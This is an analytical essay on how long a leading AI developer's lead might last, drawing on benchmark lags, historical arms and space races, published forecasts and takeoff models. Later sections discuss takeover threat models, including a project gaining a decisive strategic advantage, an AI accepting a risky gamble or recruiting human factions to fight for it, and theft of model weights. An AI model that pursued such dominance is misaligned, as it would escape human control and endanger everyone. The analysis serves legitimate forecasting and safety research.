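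The split helps explain why Barry's lag for hacking is at the long end of AISI's range. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, which it says mostly measure how well a model can construct attacks. An index with more tests of flaw-finding would have given a shorter lag. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, came to a similar verdict on the previous model, GLM-5.2, which it found was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

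Researchers don't agree on whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking have fallen since 2025, but on the 17 benchmarks the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Mozilla's data show the gap closing quickly, with the length of task that open models can handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year. That seems unlikely because developers of open models have much less compute, so at least one of the trends probably won't last.

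*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits a particular era of models. Once the leaders score close to the maximum on a test, they have little left to gain there. Followers then catch up on that test even if the leaders are pulling further ahead on harder work that it doesn't cover.

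### A small gap in points can be many months

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of Bloomberg, put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind their American rivals. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the gap had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure is from LiveBench, a collection of puzzles and tasks on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

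We can compare the 2.3-point capability gap on LiveBench with a lag of four or six months only if we know how fast the leaders' scores rise. If they gain two points a month, the gap equals about five weeks. If they gain half a point a month because they already answer most of the questions correctly, it equals more than four and a half months.

AI models' scores on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, or about five points a month. At that pace, the seven-month lag of open models would put them some 36 points behind. That gap is too large to call the models "comparable", even though the lag is about the same as the one Barry found for hacking.

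Other comparisons show the same thing with a single pair of competitors. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and that open models trailed by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete. On Raschka's index in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, which put Kimi 8 percent lower. It was three months behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best open model from an American company, was 12 percent below the leader and six months behind, twice Kimi's lag.

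The percentage gap also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model wins 3 percent fewer points than Anthropic's but loses 14 percent more (18.9 against 16.6). The difference in error rates hardly matters for a single question, but it matters a great deal in a job of a hundred steps, where any mistake can spoil the result.

In Lyptus's data, the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are 5.7 months behind, or one doubling, so when the best closed models could do tasks that take an expert about three hours, open models should have managed tasks that take about an hour and a half.

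Users can't always run the best open model themselves. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 calls for 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points lower than the top open model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points lower, so users with little hardware are further behind than the headline lags suggest. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year. Users can narrow the gap by paying a company to host a larger model. One long attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

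### Lags between the leading American firms

The nearest rival is the developer most likely to end a monopoly on AGI, and it has usually been another American company with a closed model. The lags for open models don't cover such companies, but Epoch AI's index gives the dates needed to calculate how far behind they have been.

| Level | First developer to reach it | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 150.00 (GPT-5) | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | Google after 103 days, Anthropic after 182 |
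| 153.45 (Gemini 3 Pro) | Google, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI after 23 days, Anthropic after 79 |
| 155.28 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Anthropic and OpenAI, both 5 February 2026 | Google after 14 days |
| 156.63 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Google, 19 February 2026 | OpenAI after 14 days |

The lead changed hands several times, and by early 2026 it lasted about two weeks. These short lags are very uncertain. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.27 points, but the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide. Anthropic took 182 days to match GPT-5, but would have taken 109 if Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 0.11 points higher.

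At the end of April 2026, the top four companies on the index were within 4.3 points of each other, with best scores of 159.35 for OpenAI, 156.63 for Google, 156.18 for Anthropic and 155.11 for Meta. Kimi K2.6 was 3.5 points below Meta. Meta had released its model in April, about two months after the frontier first reached Meta's score.

Scores on LiveBench are also close, but only three Chinese models were among its top fifteen in September. Many developers can be within a few points of first place while their order stays fairly stable, so a small gap doesn't show that a developer could take the lead.

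Anthropic's Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in hacking. In April 2026 it was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. If rivals had only followed the trend, Anthropic could have expected about seven months alone at that level. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. By August OpenAI had GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

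Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to twelve months. The closest rival got there sooner, but open models may take that long or longer. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open model came close to Mythos at producing working attacks, although Semgrep's own test had the open model GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of Claude at detecting one kind of flaw.

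### The forecast for GPT-3

At a workshop that OpenAI and Stanford University held in October 2020, some participants thought that the makers of models like GPT-3 might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results.

Whether the forecast was right depends on the starting date and on what counts as reproducing a result. DeepMind's Gopher fell within the forecast counting from GPT-3's publication, but missed it by at least two months counting from when OpenAI probably finished GPT-3. OPT-175B, Meta's close copy of GPT-3, took 23 months, far longer than the forecast.

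The participants could not have checked their forecast when it fell due, because DeepMind had not yet announced Gopher, which already existed and was better than GPT-3. If the first developer of AGI looks only at what competitors have released, it could likewise wrongly conclude that no one else has AGI.

Open models have caught up with later closed models much faster. They took 23 months to match GPT-3, about 14 months to match GPT-4, by Epoch AI's count, and a little over four months to match o1-preview. Part of the reason is that more companies were trying. Few organisations outside the leading labs were training very large language models in 2020, but by 2025 several well-funded Chinese developers were releasing their weights as a strategy. The lag therefore depends on which developers choose to release their weights as well as on how hard the models are to build.

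### What the lags leave out

All of these figures use release dates, but the leading developers also have unreleased models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka points out that developers may also have reached the published scores earlier with private models.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it almost four months later, on 16 April 2025. A lag measured from the release leaves out those months, as well as the time between the end of training and the announcement.

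Followers also hold models back, which has the opposite effect. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and was released 64 days after it. If Anthropic had finished its model 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished its own 30 days before publishing the weights, the replication time would be 124 days. Leaders probably wait longer in general, because they have more reason to worry about what a new ability could do. But Axios reported that Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, so followers may start to wait longer as their models become more dangerous.

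Averages of completed lags are also biased because they leave out gaps that are still open. If the leader makes an advance that nobody matches for two years, it won't affect the average until those two years are over. AISI warns that its result of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts the same range for GLM-5.2 only by public release date and with the Mythos models left out. Epoch AI's daily average is less affected, because the lag keeps growing while a gap stays open, but it too covers only models that enough people have been able to test.

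Thezvi also treats an open model's benchmark scores as a ceiling on its quality, because almost everything else about such a model, apart from speed and price, tends to be worse than the scores suggest. Closed developers have more paying business customers, and so get more feedback from real work. If that feedback improves their models in ways that benchmarks don't measure, the lag in useful ability is longer than any measured lag. AISI notes that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

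Today's lags also arose while the leaders were selling access to most of the models compared, which helped rivals. Rivals would lose that help if the first developer kept AGI to itself. But they might still be close behind, as DeepMind was with Gopher, if they had comparable compute and were already working on the same problem.

AGI is also harder to match than a score on an index. A follower can make up for weak skills with strong ones in an average, but AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work well. GLM-5.3 was level with the frontier at finding security flaws but well behind at exploiting them, and a rival with that profile would not have replicated a system that did both well. How long it takes to replicate AGI will therefore depend on the important skills that followers are slowest to match. In AISI's tests, the longer lag was in sustained work without human help, which is also the ability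 an AGI would need most to do research.

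## Estimates of the lead when AGI arrives

Published estimates of the lead at AGI range from almost nothing, if a rival steals the system, to two years. Forecasters base their estimates on past technology races, current lags between developers, or scenarios. They also measure the lead over different rivals, so two forecasts can differ without contradicting each other.

### Past races between states

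American officials faced a similar question about the atomic bomb after the Second World War. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes policymakers, military officers and scientists as obsessed with predicting when another country would have the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first one four years and six weeks after the first American test.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used past technology races to judge how far ahead a leading AI project might be. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, gives the range as a few months to a few years. The gaps in four well-known races between the United States and the Soviet Union ranged from three weeks to four years.

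| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

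As with GPT-3, the gap depends on what counts as matching the original. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 had a different and much weaker design than the American one. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, so the gap is three years instead of nine months if matching requires a two-stage bomb. Similarly, the first American in space made only a suborbital flight. An American first orbited the Earth in February 1962, ten months after the Soviet Union's Yuri Gagarin.

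Shulman (2011) asks whether a government could get months or years ahead of its competitors in AI, and lists the years in which the first five nuclear powers held their first tests: 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The nearest rival tested four years after the first power, and the other three took seven to 19 years.

The atomic bomb is a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last, because the slowest step in building a bomb was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had formally taken part in it, but the Soviet Union still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb, and Britain seven. Each had to produce its own material, since spies could not bring home enough of it. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary similarly argued that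 a country leaving a joint nuclear project has to build reactors, while one leaving a joint AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

AI rivals also start from a better position than the Soviet Union, which had to build a nuclear industry after 1945. The companies now trying to catch up already have data centres and good models. The satellite race is a closer comparison, because both countries were already building large rockets when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The United States launched its first satellite four months later, a gap close to today's lags in AI.

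Unlike bombs, AI is also worth selling. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a contribution to KatjaGrace's post that new technologies usually spread worldwide, and stay within one country or alliance mainly in wartime. A small group can use its invention only on a small scale, so it normally earns more by selling or leasing it. A developer that sold access to AGI would give rivals a product to study and distil. If the developer treated AGI as a weapon instead, rivals would not get that product, and the bomb would be the better precedent.

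Four races between the same two countries can't establish a typical gap for AI. KatjaGrace suggested studying the gaps between modern software projects instead. The lags between released AI models now provide some of that evidence.

### Leads of three years or more

A lead of several years would be unusual among software companies, though nobody seems to have counted how often it happens. Participants in an online discussion looked for leads of about three years and found a few possible examples but no statistics.

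Google's search engine was one candidate for a long lead. A participant who had switched to DuckDuckGo, a smaller competitor, found its results obviously worse, even though DuckDuckGo had worked on them for more than a decade. But DuckDuckGo had far less money, so the comparison doesn't show how long a rival with Google's resources would take to catch up. Another candidate was Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which in the 1970s developed much of what later defined the personal computer, including the on-screen desktop. It could afford a computer for every researcher before other organisations could. That advantage disappeared once manufacturers made personal computers in large numbers.

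Some long leads exist because nobody is trying to close them. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done so since, but for most of that time few thought it worth the cost. American stealth aircraft may be similar, since rival countries put less into building their own and more into better radar. AGI would be far too valuable for rivals to ignore, so these cases are weak evidence of how long a lead in AGI would last. Cases in which several well-funded competitors wanted the same thing are more relevant, and the discussion produced no clear example of a three-year lead among them.

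### A year that shrinks to six months

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought in 2019 that a lead of up to three years was possible. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) assumes that AI will change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In its scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in this period and keep their discoveries to themselves. The best company is a year ahead of the next, which Kokotajlo considers a normal gap for technology projects. Spying, leaks and sales then reduce the lead to six months.

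Kokotajlo gives two reasons the lead might last. First, leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which won't become 10 or 100 times faster just because research does. Second, a company can survive for years without selling its best technology. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit at the time and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year.

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an economy leaks much more than a single AI project does. That is plausible, but the British case still shows that a leader can try hard to keep its methods secret and fail.

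The same author later found that the argument was mistaken because a lead in ideas is not the same as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 12 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains one idea a month. The leader is a year ahead. If the whole field then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains ten ideas a month, and the 12 ideas give the leader a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 120 secret ideas.

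Whether the leader could accumulate so many depends on where its progress comes from. If both developers rely entirely on their own discoveries and speed up in the same way, the follower stays a year behind. Similarly, if two cars join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows, but the second still passes each point three seconds after the first. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work, which the follower can also use, the lead shrinks in calendar time as research accelerates. Kokotajlo's one-year lead therefore requires both that nothing leaks and that the leader makes a large share of the field's discoveries itself.

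### Estimates from the AI Futures Project

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025. China's best developer, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026, when China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power.

These figures describe the lead before AI has automated research. The scenario bases its account of 2025 and 2026 on trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. It describes its forecasts as much less certain from 2027, when AI begins to speed up its own development. The range of three to nine months is therefore an informed guess about the period before AGI, and there is no separate estimate for AGI itself.

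The scenario also has a much shorter gap. In January 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that it keeps for internal research. China steals the weights in February. DeepCent would have needed months to build an equal model, but the theft cuts that to about one month.

The AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about four to eight months in its 5 August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. This is longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

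The document doesn't give a calculation for either figure, and the group wrote all of its proposals in about a week. Gan, whose model of a pause uses both figures, calls them judgements. The shorter one agrees with measurements by Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. No comparable measurement exists for the 12-month figure, because the American developers have never halted.

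The four-to-eight-month lead is also a 2026 figure. Members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that can replace all of a company's human software engineers, so the lead would have to stay the same for one to four years to still apply when such AI arrives.

### Two years or near parity

The longest recent estimate, 12 to 24 months, comes from a May 2026 paper by Anthropic on the American lead over China in 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be transforming the world. Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead at the time of writing. It thought the United States might be able to secure the longer lead if it tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese firms from distilling American models. If it did neither, China could be close to the frontier or even ahead.

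The argument for the longer lead is based on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI takes over more of the research.

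The compute figures are evidence that Chinese developers have a serious handicap, but they don't show that it would put them 12 to 24 months behind. Chinese developers already had much less compute in 2025 and 2026, yet their models were only months behind. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and gaps in the export controls, so its forecast depends on how much of China's progress would stop if both ended, which remains uncertain. Most of Anthropic's range also lies above the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded. The company would benefit commercially from both policies it recommends.

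Officials have overestimated an AI developer's lead at least once. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese developers had narrowed the gap with Anthropic's Mythos, then the most dangerous model for hacking, faster than intelligence agencies had expected. President Trump had told Axios that the United States was beating China "by a lot".

The table lists these estimates. Only the dates of past races and the measured gap with China are data, and neither is a measurement of AGI.

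| Source and date | Rival | Estimated lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, 2011 | States | 4 years for the second nuclear power, 19 for the fifth | Data on bomb tests; no figure for AI |
| Bostrom, 2014, in KatjaGrace | Competing projects | A few months to a few years | Data on past races; judgement that AI is comparable |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | The next-best project | 1 year, falling to 6 months | Judgement |
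| *AI 2027*, 2025, in Manuel | Other companies | 3 to 9 months | Judgement, informed by trends |
| *AI 2027*, 2025, in Manuel | China's best developer | About 6 months; about 1 month for a stolen model | Judgement; the theft is fictional |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | China | 4 to 8 months | Judgement, in line with measured lags |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | China, if the US halts | About 12 months | Judgement |
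| Anthropic, 2026 | China, in 2028 | 12 to 24 months with tighter controls; near parity or a Chinese lead without | Judgement, supported by data on chips |

All of the 2026 estimates concern China, but the first rival to match AGI could easily be another American company. *AI 2027* gives the only recent estimate here that covers American rivals, a lead of three to nine months. In early 2026, actual American companies were overtaking each other within weeks. If that continued, the first developer could be 12 months ahead of China and still have a monopoly on AGI for only a month.

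### What would make the lead longer

If the first developer kept AGI secret, rivals could not distil it and would probably take longer to catch up than they do today. But complete secrecy would mean giving up income from its best model, and might make it harder to attract staff and investors who want to join the leader. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain limits full knowledge of Agent-2 to its leaders, the immediate team and a few dozen officials. The company can afford this because it sells weaker models, but Chinese spies have already infiltrated it.

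The lead would also grow if AGI needed more computing power than followers had. A rival country under export controls might be unable to buy the chips, but another American company with data centres of similar size would face less delay.

AI that speeds up research can also help the leader more than its rivals. In *AI 2027*, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the other half from extra compute. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms. If a developer without AI assistance makes one unit of progress a month, half from each source, OpenBrain makes $3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$ units. A rival whose weaker AI speeds up its work on algorithms by 50 percent makes $1.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25$ units.

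If the rival is six units behind, it needs 4.8 months to reach OpenBrain's present level. Over the next six months OpenBrain gains 12 units and the rival gains 7.5, which widens the gap to 10.5 units, or 8.4 months at the rival's current speed. If the rival then gets an AI as useful as Agent-2, it can cover that gap in a little over five months. The lead in time keeps growing only while the rival lacks similar AI.

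### What would make the lead shorter

Having many competitors shortens the leader's monopoly because only the fastest has to succeed. Suppose a rival's replication time is equally likely to be anywhere from three to nine months, the range in *AI 2027*. One rival would take six months on average. With $n$ independent rivals, the average time for the fastest is

$$3 + \frac{6}{n+1} \text{ months},$$

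which comes to 4.5 months with three rivals and four months with five. The real effect would be smaller because rivals read the same papers and run into the same obstacles, so their times aren't independent.

A follower that is too small to catch up alone might also do so by combining with other rivals. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together to share methods, data and chips. The group, led by DeepCent, ends up with almost half of China's AI compute and receives more than 80 percent of the country's new chips.

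A project that could only watch the leader would catch up more slowly than one that could copy its system. A reader in KatjaGrace's group understood Bostrom to mean that a project with access to the leader's code would still need months to change its approach, and asked why it couldn't simply run the code. Another reader replied that Bostrom's page mentions only close monitoring, not access to the code. A third suggested that even a project with the code might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, or might have computers unsuited to the code.

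Theft could eliminate the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so China could get superhuman AI right after they do. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect that they can steal a model only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. They can take Agent-1, which would speed up their research by nearly 50 percent, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out. They wait and steal Agent-2. If they had waited until OpenBrain had AGI and still managed to steal it, OpenBrain's lead could have lasted days.

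## How takeoff speed changes what a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff. A developer with a six-month lead will be only a small part of the way through a 20-year takeoff when its rival starts, but it will have finished a three-day takeoff almost six months before then.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses this comparison to argue that the first project to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The argument has four premises:

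1. The nearest rival will probably be a few months to a few years behind the leader.
2. Takeoff may take less time than that.
3. If it does, the leader will have superintelligence while its rivals are still at about human level or below.
4. A superintelligent system could use the time before a rival catches up to stop it from ever doing so.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, lists three classes. The table applies a six-month lag to an example of each.

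| Bostrom's class | Example | Lag compared with takeoff | Nearest rival when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (minutes to days) | 3 days | About 60 times as long | Has not started |
| Moderate (months or years) | 18 months | One third | Is partway through |
| Slow (decades or centuries) | 20 years | One fortieth | Has nearly finished |

Two projects would go through a fast takeoff together only by coincidence. Several could go through a slow one together, and all of them could become enormously capable without any ever being far ahead. Most current forecasts are for a moderate takeoff, which could go either way. CeSIA and many later writers would call an 18-month takeoff slow, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may expect it to last the same number of months.

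Bostrom's case that takeoff could be short rests on a simple formula:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, each gain in its intelligence adds to optimization power. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

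KatjaGrace noted in the reading group that before that point, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must then be improving about as fast as the leader, so the leader would enter takeoff with rivals close behind. Bostrom's conclusion could still hold, but only if takeoff were short even compared with that small lag.

The fourth premise is about power, and takeoff speed alone doesn't establish it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a few months' lead in superintelligence may be enough. Whether it is enough depends on what the system can do in those months, including how quickly it can act in the physical world.

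### A six-month lag in an 18-month takeoff

If both developers progress at the same constant speed, a follower six months behind still has a third of an 18-month takeoff left when the leader finishes, but only a sixth of a 36-month takeoff.

Constant speed is unlikely if better AI makes research faster. Gan models an 18-month takeoff on a scale from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1, AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Progress accelerates in the model for two reasons. First, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so the pace doubles every year from compute growth alone. Second, research with the same compute is ten times as fast with AI at the top of the scale as with AI at the bottom.

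Gan's appendix gives the month in which the leader reaches each level. Rearranging that equation gives the level $F$ that the leader has reached by month $t$:

$$F(t) = -\log_{10}\left(1 - 0.9 \times \frac{2^{t/12}-1}{2^{18/12}-1}\right)$$

In month 12, the fraction is $1/1.828 = 0.547$. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.492, and subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.508. The base-10 logarithm of 0.508 is −0.294, so the leader is at 0.294. A follower six months behind on the same path is always where the leader was six months earlier.

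| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.706 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the gap on the scale grows sevenfold. When the leader finishes, the follower has covered less than a third of the scale, whereas at constant speed it would have covered two thirds.

Part of this comes from the growth in compute, which alone would leave the follower 0.45 behind at month 18, compared with 0.33 at constant speed. The feedback from AI making research more productive raises the gap to 0.71.

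A longer takeoff helps the follower much less than the constant-speed figures suggest. Lengthening the takeoff from 18 to 36 months in Gan's equation gives a final gap of 0.60. The leader takes much longer over the early part of the scale but still covers 60 percent of it in the last six months. With acceleration this strong, the final gap depends more on the leader's speed near the end than on the total length of the takeoff.

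Even a short lag can leave a large gap. On the 18-month path, a follower one month behind would trail by 0.25 when the leader finished, and a follower two weeks behind by about 0.14. Leads among American companies lasted roughly two weeks in early 2026.

So far the follower has repeated the leader's path. In Gan's own model, the follower does research at only about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. It relies mainly on learning from the leader, which closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Running that version forward puts the follower at about 0.36 when the leader finishes, a gap of about 0.64. Without the learning, the follower would be just below 0. The gap is still large with learning because the leader covers a quarter of the scale in its last month, and the follower can't learn that fast.

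These results depend on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as productive, which is part of a scenario and not estimated from data. A follower that repeats the leader's path reaches the top of the scale six months later. The lead is therefore worth only what the leader can do in those six months, unless the leader can use them to make its advantage permanent.

### Whether a gradual takeoff can still end in dominance

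Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of this kind could be enough to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff. He started from Christiano's forecast of a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over, whether or not it chose to.

Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advances 10 times faster, a project could get the equivalent of a 30-year lead by being three years ahead. If it advances 100 times faster, about four months could be enough.

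*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar case using the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences. A coalition with about as many troops, but technology 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people.

Kokotajlo's scenario ends with a six-month lead. At 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, which is Christiano's range, that lead equals 5 to 50 years of Industrial Revolution progress, not the 15 to 150 years the post gives. It reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster, so a six-month lead supports the argument only in the upper part of Christiano's range.

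A common objection is that no project could get that far ahead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that a leader can use all published innovations as well as its own secret ones. Suppose that each year others publish 100 ideas, the leader develops 12 more that it keeps secret, and the next-best project develops 10 that it keeps secret. After three years the leader has 336 ideas and the next-best project has 330, although the leader made only a small share of the discoveries.

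This answers the objection, but the resulting lead is tiny. The rival gains 110 ideas a year, so it would gain another six in less than three weeks.

The military comparisons also leave out the time it takes to build weapons. The Gulf War coalition had spent decades building its aircraft and training people to use them. An AI developer six months ahead might have designs for far better weapons but no factories to make them. If AI can speed up design much more than construction, a lead of months in research will give a smaller lead in military power.

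The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not give the United States control of the world. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group thought the United States could have gained control if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept making bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. A third suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with a 50 percent chance of destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

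The same group discussed Spain's conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred soldiers with better technology defeated states with millions of people. Disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, thought the allies made the comparison with AI closer, because an AI could also recruit human factions to fight for it.

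Sceptics reply that trade, leaks and coalitions would keep rivals close throughout a gradual takeoff, a view often associated with Christiano. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on chips and research. One that hoards it has to rely on investors, and if the economy is growing very fast, investors who are rich today may be unable to afford frontier research in three years. The company would then lose its lead in compute even if it kept its secrets.

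A government could avoid that problem by taxing the growing economy to pay for a secret project. The argument from trade is therefore much stronger against a private company than against the United States or China.

The scale of the world economy is another obstacle. In a comment in KatjaGrace's group, Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest share of world output after a 10,000-fold increase. If it grew that large, governments could seize its assets by force. AI companies are now much bigger, but one that spent $100 billion a year would still need a thousandfold increase to match a world economy of about $100 trillion.

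Rivals could also combine against the leader. Kokotajlo expects this to be difficult because AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. A large coalition would also leak secrets to the leader, which could keep its own. However, the MIT study of 809 models attributed most performance at the frontier to compute. If that is right, rivals could gain a lot just by pooling their chips, as China's companies do in *AI 2027*, even if their best researchers never meet.

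Christiano agreed with the other side that a very fast takeoff could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. A company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might suddenly have 90 percent if AI research became far more valuable than everything else. Without such a takeoff, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The remaining dispute is over how sudden the last part of a gradual takeoff would be. On Gan's 18-month path, other companies and governments have more than a year to notice what is happening and respond, but progress then covers half the scale in the last three months. Christiano's argument works well for the first 15 months and much less well for the last three.

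### Whether AI that does AI research widens the lead

Using better AI to speed up research would also help a rival once it had similar AI, so it would permanently widen the lead only if the leader kept some of the benefit to itself.

Sytsma's RAND study models this process with two competing economies. It follows the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI ($\Delta x$), in how widely it uses AI ($\Delta z$) and in hardware ($\Delta h$), all on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's initial head start has ended, the advantages change as follows:

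$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta\dot{x} &= \lambda_x\Delta x + \beta\min(\Delta z,\Delta h)\\
\Delta\dot{z} &= \rho\Delta x + \lambda_z\Delta z - \tau\max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)\\
\Delta\dot{h} &= \mu\Delta y + \lambda_h\Delta h
\end{aligned}$$

A dot over a variable means its rate of change per year. $\beta$ measures how much a developer learns from having its AI in use, and $\rho$ measures how much that use increases as the AI gets better. $\tau$ measures how much a hardware shortage holds back AI use. $\mu$ measures how much more hardware the leader gets from its higher income, $\Delta y$.

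Each of the three $\lambda$ terms is the rate at which one advantage would grow or shrink if nothing else affected it. A negative value means the advantage fades as rivals imitate and invest. At −0.14 a year, for example, half of it is gone in about five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than its rival can, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

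When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$$

Suppose that $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows even without an intelligence explosion, because the leader learns more from each round of use than rivals can copy in the same time.

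If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the lead always grows under these conditions, because Sytsma assumes that $\lambda_z$ is negative. Scarce hardware can slow that growth, but it can also protect the leader. The leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and learns from it, while the rival can't afford to keep up. When investment is quick and hardware is scarce, a lead can grow this way even if $\lambda_x$ is negative, provided that $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$.

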